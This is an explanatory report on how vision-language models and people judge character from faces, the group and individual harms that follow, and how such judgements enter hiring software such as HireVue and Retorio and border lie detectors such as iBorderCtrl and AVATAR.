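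A small change in the instructions can be enough to get chatbots to rate faces. In Grandas and colleagues' first trials, some chatbots refused to rate attractiveness. The researchers then added two sentences telling them that their task was to rate faces on standard psychological scales and to reply only with a number. After that, the chatbots refused 10 of 6,324 requests. All ten refusals came from Claude, and most concerned the same three faces.

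Software companies routinely write instructions like these when they build products on a chatbot, so a refusal in an ordinary chat is weak evidence that the same model would refuse inside a hiring tool.

Instructions can also change what a test measures. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) told models that they were taking part in an academic study and asked them to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A stereotyped answer to such a prompt may simply be a correct prediction of what people would say.

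Lehr and colleagues think models answer so readily because developers have focused on reducing well-known kinds of bias. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated professions but did not rate male candidates higher when it advised on hiring. In their own experiments, however, the shape of a face did affect the models' judgments.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared people's judgments of competence or trustworthiness with those of models newer than the ones Lehr and colleagues tested. The closest, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), examined Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B but had no human participants.

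The researchers used an image generator with ten sliders for faces, each of which controlled a feature such as smiling or glasses. In each round, the computer moved one slider at random, and the model chose whether the old or the new picture better matched a word such as "trustworthy". The chosen picture became the starting point for the next round. The method assumes that the probability of choosing the new picture is

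P(new) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(old) − ℓ(new)))

where ℓ is how well a picture matches the word in the model's judgement. Over many rounds, the process then produces each picture with a frequency proportional to exp(ℓ), so the sliders spend most of their time in positions that the model favours. A typical position of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 means no preference. For each model and word, the researchers ran ten sequences of 2,000 rounds.

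Across the four models, glasses had the strongest link with looking intelligent and hardworking, and smiling had the strongest link with looking trustworthy. Gemini's preferences were the most extreme. For a "criminal" face, its typical position on the slider for masculinity and a receding hairline was 0.87, compared with an average of 0.65 across the models. Claude differed from the others most often, and tended to judge people with glasses as less trustworthy. Simpler tests, in which the models rated or compared pictures that differed in only one slider, produced weaker preferences.

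An extreme slider position can reflect a strong preference or just a very consistent one, because a model that always makes the same choice moves the slider further than one whose choices vary. Cherep and colleagues adapted their method from one psychologists use with people, so human participants could do the same task.

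## Who is disadvantaged by these judgements?

A model can disadvantage a whole group without responding directly to race, sex or age if it favours features that are more common in other groups. For example, GPT-4o and newer chatbots preferred competent-looking faces, which also tend to look masculine. In *Revealing Hidden Gender Biases in Competence Impressions of Faces*, people were more likely to think a face was a man's after the researchers altered it to look more competent but no more attractive. When the researchers applied the same masculine cues to photographs of real people, the cues increased perceived competence more for men's faces than for women's.

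Judging character from faces can also disadvantage some people relative to others of the same sex. In *Caring or daring*, Walker and Wänke (2017) slightly exaggerated masculine or feminine features in faces that were clearly male or clearly female. Participants judged the more masculine-looking people colder and more competent. A feminine-looking man may therefore lose out to more masculine-looking men, and a comparison between men and women would not reveal this.

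### Neutral faces that resemble expressions

People tend to judge others by an expression that their resting face merely resembles, which psychologists call emotion overgeneralisation. This can become a group bias because these resemblances differ on average between groups.

Albohn and Adams (2021), in *The Expressive Triad*, trained software to recognise expressions from the structure, colour and texture of a face, then applied it to neutral photographs of 93 White men and 90 White women. The men's faces resembled anger more, and the women's resembled fear more. People had rated the men as more dominant, and resemblance to anger statistically accounted for about a sixth of that difference. The researchers then blended neutral faces with others that looked more or less like particular expressions, and 216 students rated the results. The students rated men's faces as more dominant when they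 resembled anger more, but not reliably as less trustworthy. The evidence that resemblance to anger affects judgements of men is therefore stronger for dominance than for trustworthiness.

Face shape and racial stereotypes can have opposite effects on how people judge a face. In *Facial Resemblance to Emotions*, Zebrowitz, Kikuchi and Fellous (2010) trained small neural networks on 18 facial measurements, such as eye height and lip thickness, from White people posing expressions. They measured how strongly 312 neutral faces activated the networks, from 0 to 100. White participants rated how hostile and untrustworthy the same people looked, and the researchers combined these ratings into a danger score.

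| Neutral faces | Resemblance to anger | Resemblance to happiness | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 53 | 28 | 3.81 |
| Korean | 31 | 32 | 3.51 |
| Black | 34 | 51 | 4.17 |

Raters judged Korean faces less dangerous than White ones, and about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for resemblance to anger. They judged Black faces more dangerous than White ones, even though the Black faces resembled anger less. Controlling for the resemblance widened this gap from nearly 0.4 points to 0.5, because the Black faces' lower resemblance to anger had partly offset the effect of the raters' stereotype.

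The photographs came from different sources, which weakens the comparison of face shapes. The Korean pictures were from a university yearbook and those of Black women from a dating website, where people may pose differently. The researchers did exclude faces that appeared to have more than a slight smile.

*The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* cites studies in which people were more likely to mistake Black people's expressions for anger. A model that learned only from face shape might not make this mistake, but a vision-language model also learns from captions, which can contain the same stereotype. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that the models it tested tended to link negative traits with darker skin and positive traits with lighter skin.

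The same models rated men above the overall average on more than 60% of negative traits, and women on almost none. Which sex is worse off therefore depends on the trait a tool scores. It may favour men when it scores competence and women when it scores trustworthiness.

Resemblance to expressions does not explain every group stereotype. In *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance*, Palumbo, Adams and colleagues (2017) used the same method on 240 White faces and found that older faces resembled happiness more and anger less than younger faces did. Yet older faces scored an average of 7.3 out of 14 for competence and health combined, compared with 10.1 for younger faces. Differences in attractiveness contributed to this stereotype and resemblance to expressions did not, so the attractiveness halo looks like the better explanation for age.

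### Which features change a model's judgement?

Photographs of real people make it hard to tell which feature a model responds to. Suppose a model gives every smiling face 70 points for warmth and every unsmiling face 50. If 80% of one group's photographs show a smile and only 40% of another's do, the groups average 66 and 58. A researcher who ignores expression will find an 8-point bias, although the model responds only to smiles. If the model also deducts 8 points from every face in the first group, both groups average 58 and the researcher will find no bias.

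Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, avoided this problem by testing CLIP on 18,000 artificial faces. They used 100 starting points to produce six similar-looking people each, with one man and one woman each of Asian, Black and White appearance. Each person appeared in 30 pictures, which varied age, smile, lighting or head angle while keeping the rest fixed.

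The researchers scored each face on words that psychologists use to describe stereotypes, such as "friendly" or "competent". Their similarity scores were like those of Wolfe and colleagues, but they subtracted the face's similarity to a description with no adjective instead of one with the opposite adjective. This subtraction matters because CLIP matched even "a photo of a person" better to some groups than to others.

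Hausladen and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that differed in only one feature and measured how much the score changed in either direction. They did this 1,000 times per feature for each of eight dimensions, including warmth and competence. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Overall, race, sex and age had effects similar in size to those of expression, lighting and pose. Scores differed most between people of the same race and sex.

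These rankings depend partly on the study design. A wider range of ages would have made age look more important, and two different people differ in many features at once. A smile raised the scores for positive words and generally lowered those for negative ones. Lighting raised or lowered both sets of scores together, so it did not clearly make a face look better or worse.

Black women's faces had the lowest competence scores of any group with the least smiling expression and the highest with the broadest smile. Their competence scores also fell most steeply with age, while men's stayed roughly constant. A Black woman's result would therefore depend unusually strongly on which photograph she used, and an average over many photographs could make her group look no worse off than others.

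The pattern with age was much less clear when the researchers repeated the analysis on two large collections of real photographs. They attribute this to differences in expression, lighting and pose. The pattern could instead exist only in the artificial faces, although people who checked the edits found that they worked equally well in every group. The researchers also tested only one version of CLIP.

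Kolli and colleagues edited faces and showed that a few visible features account for most of the change in models' answers. They also compared the unedited faces by age, body type, ethnicity and sex. For each of the 25 questions, they calculated every group's average share of favourable answers and then the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation is half the gap between the groups when there are two, and it gives a range for the gap between the most and least favoured when there are more.

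| Characteristic | Groups | Average standard deviation | Implied gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 0.075 | 16 to 18 |
| Body type | 3 | 0.069 | 15 to 17 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.038 | 8 to 12 |
| Sex | 2 | 0.030 | 6 |

The models gave less favourable answers about people who looked elderly or obese. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits because it uses different faces, and an image generator asked for an "elderly" or "obese" person may add other unflattering features.

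Clothing mattered more for the groups that the models judged less favourably. Smart casual clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 8 percentage points for young people and 17 for elderly people. Business clothes raised it by 9 points for thin people and 17 for obese people. Groups with lower starting scores have more room to rise, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an older or heavier applicant could lose more by sending a photograph in casual clothes.

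Averages can hide some effects. Multiple piercings lowered men's share of favourable answers by 2.3 points but raised women's by 1.1, so the effects partly cancel out when men and women are averaged together. Skin blemishes had little effect as a category because freckles and moles made almost no difference, but acne lowered the share by 4 to 7 points, depending on the person's age.

Neither Kolli and colleagues nor Hausladen and colleagues had people judge the same faces, so their results cannot show amplification.

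### Harm that group statistics miss

A selection process can treat men and women equally on average and still shut out people with certain faces. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group have a slightly downturned mouth. A model that gives this feature a low score could select equal numbers of men and women while rejecting the applicants who have it.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
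|---|---|---|---|
| Men, other mouths | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Men, downturned mouth | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Women, other mouths | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Women, downturned mouth | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Half of the men and half of the women are selected, so the impact ratio between the sexes is 1. But people with a downturned mouth are a quarter as likely to be selected as everyone else. Breaking the figures down by race or age would not reveal this disparity either if downturned mouths were equally common in every group.

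Now suppose that 60 of the men and 40 of the women have a downturned mouth, while the model treats each kind of face exactly as before. It selects 44 men and 56 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.79. The disparity appears only because the feature is now more common among men than women. A person with a downturned mouth still has a 20% chance of selection.

The employer could correct the disparity by accepting slightly lower scores from men. That would help men as a group, but men with downturned mouths would still do much worse than other men. Removing a difference between groups can therefore leave the bias about faces in place.

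Hausladen and colleagues' results suggest that this second kind of harm, to people with disfavoured facial features, could be large, since CLIP's scores varied most between people of the same race and sex. Employers cannot measure it from demographic records, which do not include features such as mouth shape. Auditors can look for it by editing these features in photographs and comparing the scores. Whether the law protects people with disfavoured features is a separate question.

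### Facial difference and disability

People with a facial difference, such as a scar, a birthmark or facial paralysis, may face both kinds of harm. *Face Value* cites research in which even minor scars made people seem less honest and less sociable. It also links facial differences to discrimination at work and in education. *Behavioural and Neural Responses to Facial Disfigurement* describes a possible "disfigured is bad" stereotype as the counterpart of the attractiveness halo.

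This stereotype may be partly learned. *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* contrasts the Hadza with American students and online workers, who do tend to think worse of people with unusual faces. It also notes that film villains are more likely than heroes to have visible scars and similar features. A vision-language model trained on film stills and their captions could learn the same association.

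The effect may extend to people without a disability. Palumbo and colleagues cite earlier work that found older faces resemble those of people with certain genetic conditions more than younger faces do. This resemblance contributed to impressions of older people as less healthy, sociable and intelligent.

There is little direct evidence about AI models. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to describe pictures of people, with and without a disability mentioned in the prompt. Mentioning a disability led the models to speculate more, use more negative language and focus on what the person supposedly lacked. But this tests the effect of the prompt's wording, not of a visible difference in the face. Kolli and colleagues generated faces with scars but left them out of the set that the models judged.

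Group statistics are especially weak for people with facial differences because the numbers are small and the conditions vary. If one applicant in 1,000 had a facial difference, an employer with 5,000 applicants would expect about five. Even if the employer rejected all five, it could conclude little from that. A burn scar may also affect a model's judgement quite differently from a cleft lip, and people with the same condition can look very different. Enea-Drapeau, Carlier and Huguet (2012), in *Tracking Subtle Stereotypes of Children with Trisomy 21*, argue that research on attitudes to people with Down syndrome had neglected how much their facial features vary.

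Researchers are usually advised to hold expression constant when they measure the effects of race, sex or age, because most people smile in some photographs and not in others. But someone with facial paralysis may be unable to produce the smile that a model scores favourably. The model then puts them at a disadvantage linked to their disability, which a test that gives every face the same expression would miss.

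## How can face judgements enter automated hiring?

Hiring software can judge an applicant's face only if it receives a picture, which can come from a profile photo, a recorded video interview, a tool that estimates personality from a photo, or a recruiter who gives an application to a chatbot. Outsiders seldom get to examine the models, so it is much easier to establish that a product receives pictures than that the pictures change its scores. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) note in *No Thoughts Just AI* that independent fairness audits of hiring tools are very rare and that companies' own statements about fairness are often vague.

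### Profile photos beside a CV

Many employers use an applicant tracking system, which stores CVs and may score how well each one matches the job. The scoring model normally receives text and returns a number or a ranking, which a recruiter uses to decide whom to interview. A photo can come with the CV or with a social media profile that the system finds. One such system, Manatal, collects public social media data to build fuller profiles of applicants, according to *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International.

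Privacy International tested Manatal and a second platform, Talenteria, by setting up ten identical job listings and sending each one the same CV from a different test applicant. Both platforms gave identical applications different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether someone got an interview. Both also preferred CVs written by ChatGPT, even though these left out the names of employers and universities.

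The tests did not cover photos, so it remains unclear whether a face in a collected profile affects Manatal's scores. A photo may have more influence on the recruiter, who can see it beside the score. The inconsistent scores also make any effect of faces harder to detect. If the same CV can score 60 one day and 70 the next, an applicant who removes a photo and gains 5 points cannot tell whether removing it made the difference.

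### HireVue's analysis of facial expressions

In a recorded video interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera. Software scores the recording, and then either a recruiter chooses who advances or the employer applies a cut-off score. The best-known vendor is the American company HireVue (now spelled Hirevue). In 2019 it advertised "excellent insight" into applicants' social intelligence, communication skills, personality and overall aptitude for a job, as quoted by Guenzel and colleagues.

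According to *In re HireVue*, a case summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), HireVue said that it collected tens of thousands of data points from each interview, including intonation and emotions. Facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of the score, and language made up the rest. More than 700 employers used the assessments. HireVue built its models from data on employers' top performers, so a model could also learn whatever had helped those people get hired and praised.

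Even the lower weight could decide a close case. Suppose the score is a simple weighted average, and two applicants each get 60 out of 100 for their words, but one gets 80 for facial expressions and the other gets 40. If facial expressions count for 10% of the score, the applicants finish with 62 and 58. If they count for 30%, the applicants finish with 66 and 54. If the employer's cut-off is 60, only the first applicant passes in either case.

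On 6 November 2019, EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. It argued that HireVue's assessments were unfair because applicants could neither find out how secret algorithms judged them nor reasonably avoid them. It also accused the company of deceptively denying that it used facial recognition. They disagreed partly over what the term means. Many people take it to mean identifying someone, but EPIC pointed out that the FTC's definition includes software that predicts expressions or emotions from the geometry of a face.

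MIT Technology Review reported that critics feared HireVue's algorithm would favour "traditional" applicants, meaning white men, and give lower scores to disabled people and non-native English speakers. It added that such bias was very difficult to prove while companies kept their data and methods secret. The fears were plausible, but EPIC's summary gives no measurements of how the scores differed between groups or faces.

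HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. The company said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value" (Society for Human Resource Management, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). It also acknowledged the public outcry (EPIC, 2021). Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company still used intonation and behaviour. By March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated that its tools assessed no visual or audio aspects of the interview.

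Hirevue's 2026 guide for employers describes a three-step scoring process. Software transcribes the applicant's speech, a language model converts the transcript into numbers, and a statistical model uses those numbers to score the answer on a skill such as communication or problem solving. The scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with expert ratings across 99,411 answers, so they account for about 48% of the variation in those ratings. This correlation does not measure how well the applicants later did at work.

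Scoring only the words could remove a bias about faces even if the experts' ratings contained one. Suppose two applicants give the same answer, and experts who watch the videos give the better-looking one 4 points and the other 3. A model that receives only the transcript gets the same input for both, so its best prediction is 3.5 for each. Some bias could remain if better-looking people tended to phrase their answers differently.

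Not all of Hirevue's products score text alone. In June 2026, the company launched an AI interviewer that talks with applicants and ranks them for recruiters to review (Hirevue, 2026). Its English test scores fluency and pronunciation. The interviewer uses voice, so it does not judge faces, but people also form impressions of character from voices.

### The Retorio test

Retorio, a Munich start-up, went further than HireVue by estimating applicants' Big Five personality traits from a short video. Employers could then compare an applicant's profile with a job's requirements. In February 2021, journalists at the public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting published a test of what affected the results. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that putting on glasses could change the personality assessment, and shows an applicant in front of a fake bookshelf.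 *Danke for the Interview* adds that headscarves and pictures on the wall also changed the results, and calls the changes dramatic.

The difference in scores is a serious problem even though the journalists did not know anyone's true personality. Sitting in front of a bookcase does not make a person more or less conscientious, so at least one of the two scores had to be wrong. However, the test does not show that the software amplified bias, because people did not rate the same videos. Recruiters may also react to glasses and bookcases, perhaps more strongly than the software did.

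One of Retorio's customers made a similar point in an article carried by downes.ca, asking whether people are any better at judging character. Retorio's description of its product weakens this defence. In a template letter for employers to send to their staff, Retorio offers a view of applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters" and says this helps to eliminate discrimination. If the phrase means that the software learned from recruiters' impressions, averaging would have removed much of each recruiter's personal taste but kept the biases they share.

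Another template, for applicants, compares the software to a colleague "who is not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". Retorio says it regularly tests its models on FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 faces, and finds that they assess people regardless of skin colour, gender or age. Such a test compares group averages, so it could miss a penalty for a particular facial feature. The company also says its results include only factors within the applicant's control. Glasses and bookcases arguably fit that description, but a headscarf is often worn for religious reasons, and religion is among the protected characteristics that the same page quotes from Germany's anti-discrimination agency.

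### Which products still score faces?

It is unclear whether employers still use Retorio's software to choose applicants. One page of the company's website presents Retorio as a tool for coaching sales staff, service staff and managers. Another still advertises video interviews for hiring, with a personality profile that it describes as independent of gender, age and ethnicity. The Bavarian test, which showed that the software responded to the picture, dates from 2021.

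Other vendors still promote video analysis. SAP's *Streamline hiring with AI-driven video screening*, a listing for an add-on to the company's recruitment software, advertises real-time scoring of candidates and analysis of "non-verbal cues and behavioral traits". Non-verbal cues could mean facial expressions, posture or tone of voice, so the add-on probably scores faces, but this is unconfirmed. Talenteria also offers AI video interviews. Privacy International found significant limitations in them but did not establish whether a candidate's face affects the result.

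Some vendors, including HireVue and Vervoe, reject the practice. Vervoe, an assessment company, says in *Why facial analysis in hiring is wrong* that it has tools for reviewing video but has chosen not to add facial recognition. But researchers are still developing the technology. *AI-Augmented Recruitment Interviews* describes a prototype that tracks points on an applicant's face during a live interview to help the interviewer. The researchers compared its readings with electrical measurements of facial muscles and then tried it in simulated recruitment. Accurate muscle tracking would not show that facial movements are related to a person's character.

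There is good evidence that companies have sold face-based scoring and that some still advertise products that probably include it. It is not known how many employers use such scores today or how many applicants they reject because of them.

### Is structured scoring fairer than an interviewer?

Vendors argue that the alternative to software is a human interviewer, with all the biases of first impressions. Software can apply the same scale to every applicant. Hirevue also says that it trains its scoring models to avoid differences between demographic groups, and tests them for such differences before use. In simplified form, training looks for the model with the smallest value of

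prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that controls how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Without the second term, a model would copy any group difference in the ratings that helped its predictions. Hirevue also cites three outside audits, one of which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

Leaving the picture out guards against face judgements better than either the penalty or the audits. The penalty covers only groups that the developer has recorded, so a video model could still give lower scores to people with downturned mouths. A consistent scale does not help either if it rewards a certain kind of face.

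Even when a model scores only the text of an applicant's answers, recruiters may still judge the applicant's face later. Hirevue tells employers that recruiters can watch the original recordings alongside the scores. If applicants opt out of AI scoring, a recruiter rates their answers on the same scale. An applicant who opts out of AI scoring in a video assessment to avoid a biased model may therefore be rated by someone who can see their face, when the model would have received only their words.

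### Photo scores and chatbots

A tool can estimate a score for each personality trait from a single photo. A recruiter could read the scores, or a ranking program could use them automatically. Guenzel and colleagues showed that this is technically possible with LinkedIn photographs, though they oppose using it to screen applicants. Slides on their study also compare the scores with survey measures of personality for 924 people. This partly answers the objection that nobody had checked the scores of MBA graduates. The correlations averaged only 0.17 for men and 0.19 for women. It is unclear whether any employer already screens applicants with such scores.

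General-purpose chatbots are a less visible route. *BiasLab* (2026) describes how practitioners use them to summarise candidates' profiles, draft selection criteria and rank applicants. The recruiter then acts on the answer. If the recruiter uploads a CV with a photo, or a screenshot of a LinkedIn page, a vision-language model may receive the face as well. It could then apply the preferences that GPT-4o and newer models showed when they chose between faces in simulated hiring decisions. This is an inference, because those experiments did not include CVs. Asking a chatbot whether this is a good way to hire would be unwise, because the models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

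Recruiters may also use chatbots indirectly, because vendors build them into their products. According to Privacy International, Talenteria uses ChatGPT for initial screening. Hirevue uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise interviews and OpenAI's models to run its AI interviewer. Hirevue's guide says that the summaries are drawn from transcripts, and lists only text among the material it sends to OpenAI. A product may therefore include a vision-language model without sending it any pictures.

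### Do human reviewers correct a biased model?

Employers and vendors often point to human review as the safeguard against these risks. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Wilson and colleagues tested whether reviewers notice and correct a model's racial bias, in an experiment that used no photographs.

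The researchers recruited 528 people online in the United States. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three men to interview. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. They included a fifth, unqualified candidate to hide the purpose of the study. Names and membership of student or community groups indicated race.

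Participants completed one round without AI, then three with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations, but took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. For some participants, they reversed the direction of the bias. They removed rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate or the recommendations contained an error, which left 1,526. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified men, so they always favoured one group by two to one. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the White candidates.

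| AI recommendations | AI, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favour White men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

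Without AI, participants showed no clear preference. When the AI's bias was moderate, they followed it almost exactly, and when it was severe, they resisted only slightly.

Participants who favoured White men still had to choose one man from the other group, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the chosen candidates were White. For high-paid jobs, it corresponds to selecting about 95% of White candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Always following the AI would have given 0.5, the lowest ratio the design allowed. Moderate bias gives about 0.71, compared with 0.99 without AI.

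Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

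The university also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with ideas such as high status. That result is tentative because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

Participants in the experiment were probably more willing to follow the AI than people would be in some real decisions. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following its recommendation. A recruiter might resist a recommendation to reject someone who was clearly better qualified. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, and their choices did not affect anyone's job.

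Human review will probably work less well for faces. A reviewer can notice that every recommended candidate is White, but would probably not notice that most of the rejected ones have downturned mouths. A reviewer who sees the photographs may also form impressions that match the model's scores, and take the agreement as confirmation. Reviewers might do better if they judged each application without a photo and before seeing the score, although Wilson and colleagues did not test this.

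Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct a model's bias. It still supports keeping people in the process, since they can be held accountable and can respond to unusual cases. Kyra Wilson also sees some hope, because reviewers who follow a biased model should also follow an unbiased one.

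Human review also depends on which applicants the reviewer looks at. In the experiment, the screen showed all five CVs, including those the AI had not recommended. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter opens only the top 50, the recruiter can reject someone the model overrated but will not review the other 950, including any who ranked low because of how the software scored their faces.

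## What happens when security screening relies on faces?

Most face-scanning systems at airports and borders check a traveller's identity by comparing a live picture with a passport photograph or a stored image. These checks are spreading quickly in the United States. Liang (2026) reports in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* on new biometric gates at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. Kimery (2026) reports in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* that Customs and Border Protection wants to match travellers' faces at 38 terminals as they walk through without stopping. McConvey (2026) describes in *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* an expansion to land borders, where checking people in vehicles remains difficult.

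Identity checks have their own biases, although they do not judge character. Hall and Clapton (2021), in *Programming the machine*, cite studies in which face recognition misidentified women, young people and people of colour at high rates. Facial trait inference begins when software judges a traveller's intent, honesty or dangerousness. Lie detection is a borderline case, because a lie is a single act rather than a lasting trait. The best-documented system, iBorderCtrl, moved from detecting lies to judging character by using signs of lying to sort people into "bona fide" and "non-bona fide" travellers.

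### From an interview to a risk score

iBorderCtrl was a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with €4.5 million from the European Union. It aimed to speed up checks on non-EU citizens at land borders. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, a profile based partly on documents that the campaign group obtained through information requests, describes the process.

Before the trip, the traveller uploads a passport and other documents, then answers questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. Software scores the traveller's facial movements, and the traveller receives a QR code. At the border, a human guard scans the code and retrieves a risk score. The guard checks the documents, face, fingerprints and palm veins, and the system recalculates the risk. Low-risk travellers get a short check and others a more thorough one. The guard makes the final decision.

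The developers of the lie detector explain the scoring in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018). Small neural networks find the face and eyes in each video frame and detect states such as a half-closed left eye. The software summarises each second of video as 38 numbers, and another network turns these into a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The score for a question is the average over its usable seconds:

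*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The software classes the answer as truthful if *D* is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher, and unknown if it is in between. These cut-offs are close together, so a single second can decide the result. For example, scores of +0.9, −0.4 and −0.3 average +0.07, so the software classes the answer as deceptive even though two of its three seconds looked truthful.

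### How accurate was the lie detector?

O'Shea and colleagues tested the method on 32 people who packed a suitcase and then answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth, while the other 17 had false identities and a forbidden item in the case, such as soap powder used in place of drugs. The on-screen guard was a still picture, and a hidden researcher chose when to play each question.

In nine tests, the researchers trained the software on 30 people and tried it on the remaining two, one truthful and one lying. Average accuracy was 73.66% for the liars and 75.55% for the truth-tellers, but individual results ranged from 10% to 100%. If the nine tests are treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the average is 47% to 100% for liars and 57% to 94% for truth-tellers. The software probably did better than chance in this experiment, but these data don't show how much better.

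When the researchers instead mixed everyone's video and tested on seconds they had held back, accuracy rose to about 96%. This figure means little because each participant was either in the lying group or not, so a network could classify the video correctly just by recognising the person. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2020) argues that even the lower figures probably reflect overfitting, or learning quirks of the training data that do not apply to other people. The data contained 86,586 seconds of video, but seconds from the same person are too alike to count as separate evidence.

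Sex may have been one such quirk. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, it was among the 38 inputs. Seven of the ten women in the sample were in the lying group, compared with ten of the 22 men. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would have been right for 19 of the 32 people, or 59%. Sorting the nine published test pairs by sex gives the following averages.

| People tested | Tests | Average accuracy |
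|---|---|---|
| Men telling the truth | 8 | 80% |
| Women telling the truth | 1 | 38% |
| Men lying | 4 | 57% |
| Women lying | 5 | 87% |

Software that more readily flags women as lying would tend to produce this pattern, but so could chance, especially as only one test involved a truthful woman. The sample was also unbalanced by ethnicity. Thirteen of the 22 white Europeans were lying, compared with four of the ten participants whom the researchers classed as Asian or Arabic. Hall and Clapton, however, expect the system to be less accurate or biased for people unlike the mostly European men it learned from. That is plausible, but with so few people, the direction of any bias depends heavily on who happened to be in which group.

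O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little data and that the imbalance might have affected the results. They called the work a first stage that used unprocessed data and networks they had not yet tuned, and they expected a larger, more varied sample to improve accuracy.

They also answered the objection that no facial movement reliably reveals a lie. They said their software looks for combinations of many movements and does not depend on a psychological theory about any of them. Minkin and Brandner (2024) partly agree in *Borderline decisions?*, because a system with a disputed theory could still be useful if it were accurate enough. They propose that it should at least do better than trained people. According to a review they cite, untrained people correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, but parole officers in one study reached 76.7% after training. The tasks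 differed, so officers would not necessarily beat the software at a border.

### Was it only research?

In its answer to a *Parliamentary question*, the European Commission (2020) defended iBorderCtrl as a research project with no plans to pilot or deploy a working system. It said the trials had involved only project staff, and it promised a careful assessment before anyone used the results.

Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. The project's final summary, in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and promising results for individual parts of the system. Novara Media's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019) reported that travellers at the Hungarian, Latvian and Greek borders could volunteer for the interview for nine months. A project document obtained by AlgorithmWatch stated that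 the developers had designed each part for quick real-world deployment after the funding ended. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) adds that the lead company presented the results to Frontex, the EU border agency.

Despite a presentation and commercial hopes, there is no public evidence that border guards adopted the lie detector after the project. Accounts also disagree about who took part in the pilots. If only staff did, the pilots provided little evidence about ordinary travellers, but if travellers did, the results could show how often the software flagged honest people from different groups. The project has not published those results.

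The Commission also said in 2019 that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, including the statistical significance of the lie detector. Patrick Breyer, the member of the European Parliament who sued for access to the project's documents, says on his page *iBorderCtrl* that the EU refuses to release this evaluation.

### AVATAR and SPOT

The University of Arizona developed a similar system called AVATAR, a kiosk with an animated interviewer. It analyses facial expressions along with voice, body and eye signals, and sends the results to officials in real time. Its developers ran two field tests with people applying for American trusted-traveller programmes, which give pre-approved travellers faster entry. Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* reports that human officers monitored the interviews at the Nogales crossing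 on the Mexican border. The University of Arizona (2013) also announced a five-day test sponsored by Frontex at Bucharest airport.

These tests show that agencies were willing to try the kiosk, but not that it could identify liars among real travellers. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write that little is known about the outcomes of AVATAR's trials, or of a 2011 British trial that used facial and thermal images to look for stress and deception at an immigration desk. Because AVATAR combines several kinds of signal, we could not tell from its verdicts alone how much the face contributed.

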